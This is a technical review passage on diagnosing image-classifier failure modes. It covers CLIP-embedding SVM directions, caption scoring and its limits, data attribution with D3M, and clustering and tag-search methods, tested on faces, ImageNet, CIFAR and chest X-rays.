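Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language*, measured how constant the gap between image and text embeddings is. For individual pairs of photograph and caption, its length hardly varied, but its direction had an average cosine similarity of only 0.70 with the mean gap. When they averaged the embeddings over all the photographs and captions of one kind of object, the similarity rose to 0.94. Caption scoring depends on differences within a class, so the higher figure probably overstates how constant the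 gap is for this purpose. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) also finds that the distance between the centres of the image and text embeddings explains most, but not all, of the mismatch between them.

Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues also proved that linear classifiers trained with a squared-error loss and a penalty on large weights do equally well on images and texts if the gap is constant and perpendicular to the differences among images. Similar reasoning applies to the SVM. If every image has the same component along the gap, a weight in that direction adds the same amount to every score. The constant $b$ can supply that amount without lengthening $w$, so the trained $w$ has no component along the gap.

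In practice, a classifier trained on images performs somewhat worse on text. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on photographs to detect 80 kinds of object and then tested it on captions. Its F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses and is 100% for a perfect classifier, averaged 67.9% across the objects on photographs and 54.3% on captions. Subtracting the average photograph embedding from the photograph embeddings, and the average caption embedding from the caption embeddings, raised the caption score to 61.7%. A classifier with random weights scored about 4%.

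Another of their experiments is closer to the task of caption scoring. They described groups of images in words, such as waterbirds on land, ran the classifier on the descriptions, and correlated its performance on the text with its accuracy on real images of each group. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 would mean they are unrelated.

| Dataset | One plain description per group | Label probabilities averaged over several improved descriptions |
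|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Faces (FairFace) | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Coloured shapes (dSpritesV) | 0.67 | 0.79 |

For faces, a single plain description was almost useless, so methods that score only one wording per attribute may be unreliable. Improved descriptions gave an accurate prediction for waterbirds on land, where the predicted accuracy was 32.6% and the real figure was 32.3%. But they sometimes pointed to failures that didn't exist. For triangles in pink, a colour absent from the classifier's training data, the predicted accuracy was 50.4%, but the classifier got 98.6% of the real images right.

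### Word order, attributes and negation

CLIP often treats a caption as an unordered collection of words. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tests this with pairs of captions that contain the same words in a different order, and models like CLIP score only slightly above chance. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, built a larger test with 28,748 questions about attributes, such as whether a picture shows "the crouched cat and the open door" or "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same paper found that models could still match captions to pictures well when the words were shuffled, so training on that task does little to make a model learn word order.

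The candidate list for cats includes both "a photo of a white cat on a black background" and "a photo of a black cat on a white background". If CLIP gives the two captions nearly the same embedding, their scores can't show which kind of cat is hard.

The image embeddings contain more than the captions can express. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, used artificial scenes with two objects. Linear classifiers fitted to the image embeddings identified an attribute of a given object, such as its colour, with 95% to 99% accuracy, even for combinations absent from their training data. But CLIP chose the correct caption over one with the attributes swapped only 50% to 56% of the time. An SVM fitted to images could therefore rely on a combination of attributes that no caption in CLIP's space describes properly. Koishigarina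 and colleagues reduced the problem by applying a learned linear transformation to the text embeddings, without retraining CLIP.

CLIP handles negation even worse. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) tested it on multiple-choice questions with four descriptions of a picture. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description named something present, but 3% of the time when it described something as absent. One of the top captions for the hard faces in the class "young" was "a photo of a man who has no beard". CLIP may have embedded this caption much like one about a man with a beard, and a beard could well make a young man look older. Only looking at the images can show whether the men in them have beards.

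Newer embedding models have solved only some of these problems. Alhamoud and colleagues found that larger versions of CLIP and the newer models SigLIP and AIMV2 did no better on negation, and *Bi-MCQ* (2026) describes the problem as unresolved. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports that a retrained CLIP gained 21.9% on a test of word order but only 5.8% on attributes. *ABE-CLIP* (2025) notes that earlier fixes generalise poorly to new combinations. Tran and Rossetto found that a model that embeds text with the language model Llama 3 handled paraphrases somewhat better than the others, but did poorly when they cut queries down to keywords.

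The modality gap also persists. *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) describes it in both CLIP and SigLIP, and *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that narrowing it after training can make a model perform worse.

### Scoring and flagging training images

Scoring images avoids these problems because the SVM was fitted to images. To locate a failure mode in the training data, Jain and colleagues embed every training image with CLIP, process the embeddings as they did for the validation images, and compute each image's decision value with the SVM for its class. Once CLIP has embedded an image, computing its decision value takes 512 multiplications and some additions.

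They use the values in two ways. They can rank the images of a class and take the $K$ lowest, or they can flag every image with a negative value:

$$\mathcal{H} = \{(x, y) \text{ in the training set} : h^{y}(\text{CLIP}(x)) < 0\}$$

Here $h^y$ is the decision function of the SVM for class $y$. Decision values from different SVMs aren't comparable, so the $K$ lowest are chosen separately in each class.

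A flag means that an image resembles validation images that the classifier got wrong. The classifier may still have classified the flagged image correctly. The faces classifier, for example, got nearly all of its training images right, including the flagged ones.

A threshold of zero also flags many correctly classified images, because the SVM gives right and wrong answers equal total weight however rare the wrong ones are. In the earlier example of 800 correctly classified cats and 200 misclassified ones, the SVM flags 140 errors and 160 correctly classified cats, so fewer than half of the flagged images are errors. The lowest-ranked images should contain a higher share of errors. Ranking is therefore better for finding clear examples, while flagging is better for covering as much of a subpopulation as possible.

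### Which training images cause the failure?

The training images that an SVM flags resemble the classifier's failures but may not cause them. Among the images labelled "old", the SVM tends to flag women. Those photographs don't cause the failure on old women, and deleting them would make it worse, because there are already too few of them. The SVM has no information about how training images affect the classifier, and each SVM covers only one class, so it can't identify images of young women as a cause of errors on old women.

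Data attribution estimates how much each training image contributes to a particular prediction. The direct way would be to delete one image, retrain the classifier and compare, but that would take tens of thousands of training runs. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, use an approximation instead. For a validation image $z$, let $p$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, and let $f = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is higher the more the classifier favours that label. They approximate $f$ as a sum of separate contributions from the images in the training set $D$:

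$$f(z; D) \approx \sum_{i \in D} \tau_i(z)$$

A positive $\tau_i(z)$ means that training image $i$ helps the classifier get $z$ right, and a negative one means it hurts. A method called TRAK estimates these numbers by computing how the classifier's output for each image would change with small changes to the network's weights. Roughly, a training image gets a large positive $\tau_i(z)$ if learning from it moves the weights in a direction that also favours the correct label for $z$. TRAK averages the estimates over many networks, typically 100, each trained on half of the data.

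To find the images that hurt the weakest groups, they average the contributions over each group of validation images, such as old women, to get $\tau_i(g)$. They then combine the groups into one score per training image:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\,\tau_i(g)}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}}$$

The loss $\ell_g$ measures how badly the classifier does on group $g$, so the groups with the worst performance get the most weight. Suppose there are only two groups, old women with a loss of 1.5 and old men with a loss of 0.5. Their weights are then 0.73 and 0.27. An image that contributes −0.02 for old women and +0.03 for old men gets a score of about −0.007, even though it helps the men more than it hurts the women. D3M removes all images with negative scores and retrains the classifier.

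They tested this on faces with 40,000 training images from the majority groups (old men and young women) and 10,000 from the minority groups. By removing about 10,000 images, D3M raised accuracy on the worst group from 56.7% to 75.6% and average accuracy over the four groups from 78.0% to 81.1%. Randomly deleting majority images until all groups were the same size removed 30,000 images and reached only 68.5% on the worst group. Because they retrained after deleting the images, D3M's result is experimental evidence that the removed images, taken together, contributed to the failure, but it doesn't confirm the score of any single image.

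Many of the most harmful images had wrong labels. The groups with the lowest scores included faces with grey hair labelled "young" and faces with bushy eyebrows or a five o'clock shadow labelled "old". When Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues removed the five lowest-scoring groups of this kind, worst-group accuracy reached 68.4%. Ranking images by failure direction alone would not distinguish these mislabelled images from correctly labelled ones that look similar.

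D3M needs to know which validation images belong to which group, so it can't discover an unknown failure mode. A variant called Auto-D3M works without that information. For each class, it lists the contributions $\tau_i(z)$ for every validation image, finds the direction in which these lists vary most, and treats the 35% of images at the weaker end as the group to help. It reached 76.0% on the faces, about the same as D3M. On Waterbirds, it raised accuracy on the worst group from 57.9% to 81.0%, compared with 87.2% for D3M.

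On ImageNet, this direction separated tench photographed with a person from tench without one, matching a pattern the SVM found from CLIP embeddings. For red wolves, coat colour defined the weak group. Its accuracy rose from 22.6% to 39.3% with Auto-D3M, and to 52.4% when people sorted the validation images by hand. Overall ImageNet accuracy fell by at most 0.3 points. Each class has only 50 test images, so the gains for individual classes are uncertain.

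Attribution requires access to the network's weights and training many networks, whereas the SVM requires only the classifier's predictions. The two methods could be combined by using the validation images on the hard side of the SVM's boundary as the group that D3M requires. D3M would then look for the training images that cause that failure mode.

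## Do the directions match real failures?

The SVM returns a direction and a top caption for every class, even if the class has no failure mode. Jain and colleagues therefore first tested the directions on datasets where they had planted a failure, so they knew what the SVM should find. They then tried ordinary datasets, where they had to look for supporting evidence afterwards. The results are from 2022, and most of the base classifiers were ResNet-18s, small image networks with 18 layers.

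### Old women and young men

The training set for the face experiment came from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity faces. It had 24,812 photographs each of old men and young women, but only 6,203 each of old women and young men. On CelebA's test images, the base classifier got 90% of old men and 92% of young women right, compared with 54% of old women and 57% of young men. Old women and young men, the two hard subpopulations, made up 33% of the test images but 89% of the images that the SVMs flagged as likely errors.

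Given the accuracies above, only about 71% of the classifier's errors were on old women and young men, so a perfect predictor of errors would have scored lower than 89%. These two groups made up a larger share of the faces the SVMs flagged because the SVMs ignored scattered errors, but the classifier got many of the flagged faces right.

Jain and colleagues also ranked the test faces by decision value and counted how many of the lowest-ranked ones belonged to the hard subpopulation. They compared this with four other rankings:

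- The base classifier's own confidence.
- The confidence of a classifier that they stopped after 10 of 30 passes through the training data, before it had much time to memorise exceptions.
- Domino, set to form two clusters.
- Learning from Failure, which trains a deliberately biased classifier and treats the images it struggles with as hard.

Learning from Failure creates the bias through its loss, $(1-p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label and $q$ is 0.7. This loss multiplies the influence each image would have under the usual cross-entropy loss by $p^q$. An image with $p = 0.9$ keeps 93% of its influence, while one with $p = 0.1$ keeps 20%. The classifier therefore learns mostly from images it already classifies well, which makes it more likely to rely on shortcuts such as gender.

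The SVM found the hard faces more consistently than any of the four other methods. But it had an advantage over the methods based on confidence, because it learned from a validation set with equal numbers of old men, old women, young men and young women. Developers who don't know about a failure are unlikely to have such a set.

The run whose validation set had the same four-to-one imbalance as the training set is therefore more realistic. If the classifier's accuracy for each gender were the same as on the test set, it would misclassify about 370 of the 810 old women and about 310 of the 3,240 old men. Women would account for just over half of the errors in the class "old", compared with 83% in the balanced set. The SVM still ranked the hard faces better than confidence, the only other method in this comparison.

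It also did better than confidence on the unaltered CelebA dataset, where the link between age and gender is weaker. Women made up 39.5% of the old faces but 55.0% of the errors on them, and men made up 31.6% of the young faces but 57.1% of the errors on them.

### Missing subclasses, coloured digits and noisy photographs

To plant a failure in CIFAR-100, Jain and colleagues removed 75% of the training images of each class's weakest subclass, such as beavers among the aquatic mammals. They had identified these subclasses with a classifier trained on the full data. Averaged over the classes, the images with the lowest decision values included more of the depleted subclass than the images with the lowest confidence did. This was a favourable test, because the depleted subclasses were the hardest ones even before the images were removed.

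Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits with a red or green tint. The task is to separate low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so a digit's shape predicts its label only 75% of the time. The tint matches the label in 90% of the training images but in only half of the validation and test images. A classifier could therefore do better in training by relying on tint than on shape, but would then fail on the test images.

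The cross-validation score rose as the researchers increased the share of training images with a matching tint. They didn't report how many of the flagged digits had a misleading tint, so the rising score is only indirect evidence that the direction represented colour. The flipped labels may also have created a second failure mode, since a 3 labelled "high" is hard for any classifier that relies on shape.

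The last planted failure was random noise, added with code from the ImageNet-C benchmark to 10% of ImageNet's training images and half of the validation and test images. The classifier's test accuracy was 43.0% on noisy images and 48.9% overall, which implies 54.8% on clean ones. Noisy images accounted for only about 56% of the errors, not much more than their 50% share of the test set. The SVMs still ranked more noisy images as hard than the classifier's confidence did. Some of the hardest photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, were clean but showed the fish in strange positions. Because the planted failure was so weak, giving weight to something else may have been correct.

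### How the score responds to a stronger failure

When Jain and colleagues strengthened the planted failure in the face and CIFAR-100 experiments, the cross-validation score rose, as it had with the coloured digits. For the faces, they varied the gender imbalance from one-to-one, which plants no link, to eight-to-one. In both experiments, higher scores went with lower accuracy on the hard subpopulations.

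The score can therefore help a developer decide which classes to examine first. However, it may increase partly because a stronger bias produces more errors in the hard subpopulation, which gives the SVM more examples to learn from. The experiments also don't establish a threshold above which a failure mode is probably real, and a score of 65% may mean something different for faces than for X-rays.

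### Failures that nobody planted

A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 gets 93% of the test images right, which leaves few errors to study. Jain and colleagues therefore trained one on a fifth of the training images, which lowered its accuracy to 79%. The SVMs identified white cats on grass and black dogs as hard, and brown cats and white or brown dogs indoors as easy. The researchers found similar failure modes when they repeated the experiment with four-fifths of the training images.

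In ImageNet, the SVM for tench separated easy photographs, in which a person held the fish, from hard ones without a person. The SVM for red wolves separated photographs by coat colour.

Neither dataset has labels for details such as whether a cat is white or a fish is in someone's hands. To measure accuracy on hard subpopulations, the researchers took the caption the SVM scored lowest for each class, such as "a photo of a white cat on the grass", and used CLIP to find the test images of that class closest to it. They did the same with the highest-scoring caption. On both datasets, the classifier's average accuracy across classes was lower on the images closest to the lowest-scoring captions than on those closest to the highest-scoring ones. For ImageNet, this average over a thousand classes is much more reliable than the result for tench or red wolves alone.

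### A partly circular test

This test uses CLIP at every step. The SVM finds the direction and the caption from CLIP embeddings, and CLIP also determines which test images count as white cats on grass.

This result wasn't guaranteed, because the researchers chose the captions using errors on validation images and measured accuracy on separate test images. If the SVM had only fitted noise, the test images closest to its hard caption should have been about as easy as the rest of the class. The lower accuracy is therefore good evidence that the caption leads to a region of CLIP's embedding space where the classifier makes more errors. It is weaker evidence that the images in that region show white cats on grass, or that white fur and grass make them hard.

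Jain and colleagues looked at the images closest to several captions, including "a photo of a brown domestic cat inside", and found that they matched the descriptions. This makes it unlikely that CLIP had badly misunderstood those captions. But the closest images are the ones most likely to match, so this check doesn't show how many white cats on grass, for example, CLIP missed, or whether the classifier fails on those too. It also can't rule out that a hidden attribute causes the failures. If white cats on grass tend to appear smaller in the picture, size could be the real problem.

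Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, worked out how mistakes by an automatic labeller affect such a measurement. Let $S$ be the images that really have an attribute, $C$ the images that CLIP assigns to it, and $e$ an error by the base classifier. Then

$$p(e \mid C) = p_C\; p(e \mid C, S) + (1-p_C)\; p(e \mid C, \lnot S)$$

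where $p_C$ is the share of the assigned images that really have the attribute. Suppose the classifier gets 40% of white cats on grass wrong and 20% of other cats, and that 70 of the 100 images CLIP finds are white cats on grass. If CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, the measured error rate is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 20% = 34%. The measurement then understates the failure, and one can recover the true rate:

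$$p(e \mid S) = \frac{p(e \mid C)\,p_{\lnot C} - p(e \mid \lnot C)\,(1-p_C)}{p_C + p_{\lnot C} - 1}$$

Here $p_{\lnot C}$ is the share of the remaining images that really lack the attribute. If it is 95% and the error rate on all the remaining images is 21%, the formula gives (0.34 × 0.95 − 0.21 × 0.3)/0.65 = 40%. Someone has to label a sample of images by hand to find $p_C$ and $p_{\lnot C}$.

If CLIP and the classifier tend to make mistakes on the same images, the measured error rate can be high for a group that the classifier handles well. Suppose the classifier gets 20% of white cats on grass wrong, the same as for other cats. But 30 of the 100 images that CLIP selects as white cats on grass are blurry images of something else, and the classifier gets half of those wrong. The measured error rate for white cats on grass is then 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 50% = 29%, instead of 20%.

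Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that methods like the SVM implicitly assume that the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, but their experiments showed that this isn't always true. Gannamaneni had earlier found that CLIP recognises attributes such as age and gender well in celebrity portraits but less well in street scenes, where people are partly hidden or poorly lit. Other image classifiers probably struggle with the same pictures, which could explain why the mistakes are sometimes related.

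The simplest solution would be to have people label a few hundred cats by colour and setting without knowing which ones the classifier got wrong. For ImageNet, D3M offers some independent support because it found the same divisions among tench and red wolves without using CLIP. Researchers still use CLIP similarity to define hard groups. *DEXTER* (2025), for example, finds words that strongly activate a class and assigns the images closest to those words to an error slice. Its tests used CelebA and Waterbirds, whose annotations allow a direct check.

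### Do the directions describe the classifier or the data?

Jain and colleagues took the captions they had found for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and tested them on a second ResNet-18, a deeper ResNet-50 and a ViT-B, which is a transformer rather than a convolutional network. The images closest to the hard captions were harder for all of these classifiers. The captions worked almost as well as those chosen separately for each one.

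This suggests that a failure direction partly describes the data. All of these classifiers were trained on ImageNet, so their training data had the same shortage of tench without people and the same labelling mistakes. Some images may also be hard for any classifier, because the object is small or ambiguous. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It is also as circular as the original test, because it used CLIP to find the hard images.

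Experiments in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023) also support the idea that shared training data matters. The method captions misclassified images, extracts common keywords, and scores each keyword by how much closer it is to the images the model got wrong than to those it got right. On artistic versions of ImageNet's subjects, the top keyword for a ViT-B with ordinary supervised training was "hand drawn illustration", which scored 2.02. For a ViT-B trained as part of CLIP, no keyword scored above 0.64. CLIP learned from a much wider range of pictures, which probably included many more drawings.

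Failures also seem to depend on architecture. Kim, Mo and colleagues found that a ResNet had more trouble with complex scenes than a vision transformer did. A developer can therefore use one classifier's failure directions as a first list of problems to check for in another, but the directions may not explain how either classifier makes its decisions. Konforti and colleagues similarly object that explanations from CLIP and other outside models are only indirectly related to the source of an error.

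### Tests by other researchers

Two groups ran the SVM on ResNet-50s in 2023. In *FACTS*, Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues compared the SVM with Domino and with their own clustering method, which first makes the classifier rely more heavily on spurious correlations. They measured precision at 10, the share of the top ten images in a method's ranked list that belong to a given hard group. They scored each group using the method's best-matching list, then averaged the scores over the groups.

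| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA hair colour | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.19 |
| Domino | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.24–0.27 |
| FACTS | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.56–0.62 |

The SVM's results on the first two datasets confirm that it can find a known failure in a classifier that the method's inventors didn't train. The hair-colour task had one hard group, blond men, so the SVM and Domino differ by two photographs out of ten.

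NICO++ shows everyday objects in different surroundings, and each class in this test had five hard groups. The SVM returns only one list of ten images per class. Even if all ten came from hard groups, they would be split among the five, so the average precision could not exceed 0.2. The SVM's score of 0.19 is therefore low because it has only one direction, and is little evidence of how well it chose the ten images.

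Kim, Mo and colleagues compared their keyword method with the SVM, Domino and the confidence of a classifier stopped early in training. On Waterbirds and the hair-colour task, they tested how well each method picked out members of a hard group, such as blond men. The keywords did much better than the other three. This makes sense because once the method has found the keyword "man", CLIP only has to recognise men, which it does well, while the SVM's decision value combines gender with everything else that helps predict errors. If a failure mode has an obvious name, searching for that name may be a better way to collect examples than ranking images by decision value.

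More recent papers have developed other methods and rarely run the SVM. Konforti and colleagues cite it but compare their method with Domino and several others. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) also leaves it out of its comparisons. Gannamaneni and colleagues examined newer classifiers, including a vision transformer, but searched through combinations of predefined attributes.

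*FailSAE* (2026) is closer to the original idea, because it uses directions in CLIP's internal representation to predict when CLIP itself will misclassify an image. However, it feeds many directions into a five-layer network instead of a linear classifier. There is still little direct evidence about how well a single linear direction works for large, recent classifiers.

### Chest X-rays

Medical images often come with records of how they were taken, so researchers can check a direction without using captions. Jain and colleagues used ChestX-ray14, a set of X-rays labelled for 14 conditions, and treated each condition as a separate yes-or-no task. One condition was effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. In the class "no effusion", the images the SVM ranked hardest were blurrier and darker than those it ranked easiest, and many were AP (front-to-back) images.

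X-rays pass through the patient from front to back in an AP image and from back to front in a PA image. PA images are usually clearer, but the patient has to stand for them. AP images made up 38% of the "no effusion" class, 55% of the classifier's errors in it and 60% of the images that the SVM flagged there. The classifier got 12.6% of the class wrong, which works out to an error rate of about 18% on AP images and 9% on PA images. The SVM flagged 28% of the class, or about 44% of the AP images and 18% of the PA images.

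The direction therefore matches a real difference in accuracy, and the evidence comes from recorded facts. Among patients who did have an effusion, AP images were easier to classify than PA images, so the difference isn't simply due to AP images being less clear. The pattern fits a classifier that treats an AP image as a sign of illness. For another condition, a mass in the lung, AP images were hard among the ill patients instead.

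It is less certain that the classifier uses the view itself. Patients who can't stand are often sicker and may have other conditions that resemble an effusion. Many of the images have "AP" or "portable" printed on them. The SVM could have found the same direction whether the classifier was responding to the view, the other conditions, or the printed text.

A newer classifier also performs differently on the two views. *CLARiTy* (2025) reports results for a vision transformer on 25,595 X-rays from the same collection. At the higher of two resolutions, its AUC, averaged over the conditions, was 0.803 on AP images and 0.822 on PA images. This small gap doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because AUC within one view depends only on how the classifier ranks patients within that view. If the classifier raised the score of every AP image by the same amount, its AUC on AP images would stay the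 same, but more healthy patients would cross the threshold for a diagnosis.

The AUC for all images together was 0.825, higher than for either view alone. So, on average, the classifier ranked an ill patient above a healthy one more often when their X-rays came from different views than when they came from the same view. We would expect this if AP patients are more often ill and the classifier gives them higher scores.

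Other methods have also linked errors to the view of the X-ray. Yu and colleagues searched for error slices in a ResNet-50 trained on a different collection, CheXpert. They found a slice of frontal images among ill patients and a slice of images taken from the left side among healthy patients.

*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* planted wrong labels among frontal X-rays and found that "portable" was one of the most distinctive words in the records of the resulting errors. But when it used only the images, its clusters isolated the affected group no better than a list of all the errors did; both had a precision of 67%. Clustering helped more with a planted rare group, where its precision was about twice the 30% achieved by listing all the errors.

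Some failures may depend on image properties that are harder to name. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* groups X-rays by their balance of coarse and fine detail, without embeddings. Accuracy, measured by AUC, varied more across these groups than across random groups of the same size and mix of labels, sometimes almost twice as much. According to the paper, embeddings may suppress such differences, but CLIP's embeddings did capture added noise in the ImageNet experiment and blur in the X-rays.

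Changing the view while keeping the patient the same would test more directly whether the view causes the errors. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, trained an image generator to do this and report that its images can reveal when a classifier relies on a shortcut. A separate network classified 99.6% of the altered X-rays as having the new view, but another network's predictions of whether the patient had an effusion matched the original label only 72.6% of the time. Some of those mismatches may be the second network's mistakes, but in others the generator may have changed the signs of disease along with the view.

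## What do clusters, tags and concepts find that a single direction misses?

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the SVM's single direction per class captures only the most prominent failure mode. Other methods can return several error slices per class. Some group the images into clusters, some label every image with tags and look for combinations that lower accuracy, and others use a network that identifies the concepts in an image before classifying it.

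### Clusters that take the errors into account

Ordinary clustering groups similar images whether or not the base classifier gets them right. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that appending each image's loss to its embedding often missed the groups the classifier handles poorly, probably because the loss is only one number among hundreds. Their method, Domino, instead fits a mixture model to each validation image's CLIP embedding $z$, true label $y$ and predicted label $\hat y$.

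A mixture model treats each image as coming from one of several hidden clusters. In Domino, every cluster has a share of the images, a bell-shaped distribution of embeddings around a centre, a probability for each true label and a probability for each predicted label. The fit maximises

$$\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j} P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,\bigl[P(y_i\mid S_j)\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)\bigr]^{\gamma}$$

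where $S_j$ stands for membership of cluster $j$. The constant $\gamma$ sets how much the labels and predictions count compared with the embedding.

Suppose the classifier labels an old woman "young". In cluster A, 10% of the images have the predicted label "young", and in cluster B, 80% do. With $\gamma = 1$, her predicted label favours B over A by a factor of eight. Her embedding can easily outweigh that. Domino compresses long embeddings to 128 numbers, but even these can easily favour one cluster by a factor of thousands. Eyuboglu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 10, which raises the factor of eight to about a billion. A higher $\gamma$ gives clusters with more consistent errors, but the images in them may have less in common.

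Domino fits 25 clusters by alternately estimating how likely each image is to belong to each cluster and recalculating each cluster's properties from those estimates. It then returns the clusters in which the predicted labels differ most from the true ones. This comparison uses the totals for each label, so a cluster with equal numbers of old faces that the classifier labelled "young" and young faces that it labelled "old" would appear to have no errors. Such mixtures are less likely because each cluster starts with almost entirely one kind of outcome, such as old faces labelled "young".

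To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a trained classifier and a planted weak group. The data were photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The weak group was either rare (1% to 10% of its class), tied to a planted correlation (strength 0.2 to 0.8) or given noisy labels (up to 30% wrong). Domino identified the planted group in 36% of the settings, and earlier methods identified it in at most 23%. Some of Domino's misses may not be real failures of the method, because a trained classifier can have other weaknesses that nobody planted. Scores were often higher when the researchers simulated classifiers whose remaining errors were random.

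Domino's advantage depended on the kind of failure. For rare groups and noisy labels in photographs, an average of 64% of Domino's ten top-ranked images belonged to the planted group, about twice the share for the next-best method. For correlations, which made up 520 of the 984 settings with photographs, Domino did worse than a baseline that only sorts the images by true and predicted label. This makes sense because if a classifier uses gender as a clue to age, most of the old faces it labels "young" are women, so listing those errors already isolates the group. A developer who suspects a strong correlation should therefore look through the sorted errors first.

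Domino took some of its ideas from Spotlight, an earlier method by d'Eon and colleagues. Spotlight searches the embedding space for the round region where the classifier's average loss is highest. The region needs a minimum size, which Eyuboglu and colleagues set at 2% of the validation images, because otherwise it could shrink to a few high-loss images. Since the loss measures only how wrong an answer is, Spotlight can't distinguish false positives from false negatives when there are two labels, and may put both in one region.

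### Making the bias stronger first

FACTS, the clustering method that Yenamandra and colleagues compared with the SVM, starts by training a classifier that is more biased than an ordinary one. An ordinary classifier trained on NICO++, the dataset of objects in different surroundings, fits its training images almost perfectly. Its training accuracy was only 0.1 points higher on images where the planted correlation held than on those where it didn't, so its training mistakes give almost no information about the correlation.

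Yenamandra and colleagues therefore retrain the classifier with a heavy penalty on large weights, which pushes it towards the simplest available rule, such as "grass means bird". The gap in training accuracy grew to 23 points. To choose the penalty without knowing the groups, they pick the one for which the classifier's probability for the correct label varies most within each class. A wide spread suggests the classifier is confidently right about some images of a class and confidently wrong about others. They then fit a separate mixture of 36 clusters for each class, using the biased classifier's raw scores and CLIP embeddings.

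Most of the improvement came from the biased classifier. In the NICO++ version with the strongest correlation, precision at 10 was 0.38 for clusters based on CLIP embeddings alone, 0.58 for clusters based on the raw scores alone, and 0.62 for the combination. But FACTS is designed only for spurious correlations and assumes no image contains more than one misleading attribute. It also analyzes a deliberately biased version of the classifier, which may rely on clues that the classifier in use has mostly learned to ignore.

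Precision at 10 overstates how useful all these clusters would be to a developer, because it counts only the top ten images of the best-matching cluster. For each hard group, Yenamandra and colleagues also took as many images from the best-matching cluster as the group contained and measured how much of the group they recovered. The average was 34% for FACTS and 15% for Domino. A cluster can therefore provide ten good examples of a failure mode and still miss most of the images that the failure affects.

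### Searching through tags

A cluster still has to be described, and its images may share nothing that a person would put into words. *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023) describes the images before looking for failures. It uses a tagging network called RAM to list what is in each image, such as "grass", "zoo" or "walking", and then looks for tags that go with low accuracy. Every error slice therefore has a description from the start.

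For each class $c$, they drop the rare tags, which leaves about 100, and try every combination of up to four. Let $S$ be a combination of $n$ tags, $A_S$ the classifier's accuracy on the images of the class that have all of them, and $A_c$ its accuracy on the whole class. The combination counts as a failure mode if

$$A_S \le A_c - a \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_{S\setminus t} \ge A_S + b_n \;\text{ for every tag } t \text{ in } S$$

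and if at least $s$ images have all the tags. $S\setminus t$ means the combination without tag $t$. The first condition requires a large drop in accuracy. The second makes the description minimal, because removing any tag has to give an easier set of images. Rezaei and colleagues usually set $a$ to 30 percentage points and $b_n$ to 10 points for two tags, 5 for three and 2.5 for four.

On Living17, a set of 17 broad animal classes from ImageNet, the classifier's accuracy on apes was 86.23%, but on ape images tagged "black", "hang" and "branch" it was only 41.88%. On new images, accuracy was 69% to 73% with one of these tags, 55% to 56% with two, and 41% with all three. The problem is therefore worst for black apes hanging from branches, and scoring each tag separately would have underestimated it.

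With $s$ set to 30, the search found 132 failure modes across the 17 classes in under five minutes. Of these, 36 had one tag, 68 had two, 24 had three and 4 had four. The 88,400 images were the classifier's training images. Rezaei and colleagues had fine-tuned it for only five passes, and it still misclassified enough of them to study.

Such a large search will find some low accuracies by chance. A hundred tags give about four million combinations of up to four tags. A random set of 30 ape images would have accuracy at least 30 points below the class average only about once in 60,000 draws, but across millions of combinations that could still produce dozens of false discoveries. Most combinations have too few images to qualify, which reduces the risk, but the findings still need to be checked on new images.

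PRIME did well on that check. About 86% of the 132 failure modes had a drop of at least 25 points on unseen images. For the faces, about 79% had a drop of at least 20 points. The drops did tend to be smaller on unseen images. Every failure mode in Living17 had a drop of at least 30 points on the images used to find it, but those with three tags averaged 26.8 points on unseen images. Selecting extreme results usually has this effect, and the shrinkage is small enough that most of these failure modes must be real.

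Errors by the tagging network limit what the search can find. In a sample of 100 butterfly photographs, about 87% of RAM's tags were correct, and RAM found about 82% of the attributes that were present. If it misses attributes independently, it would give all three tags to only about 55% of the images that have three given attributes. A tag also isn't tied to a particular object. Accuracy was 35% on photographs tagged "fox", "zoo" and "white", compared with 82% for foxes overall, but "white" could describe the fox or something behind it.

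### Does distance between embeddings reflect shared attributes?

Rezaei and colleagues argue that embedding-based methods rely on a poor measure of similarity. They tested this on celebrity faces with 40 annotated attributes. Two faces that shared at least five attributes were further apart in CLIP's space than two random faces 34% of the time, and 25% of the time when they shared at least seven. If shared attributes made no difference to distance, this would happen 50% of the time.

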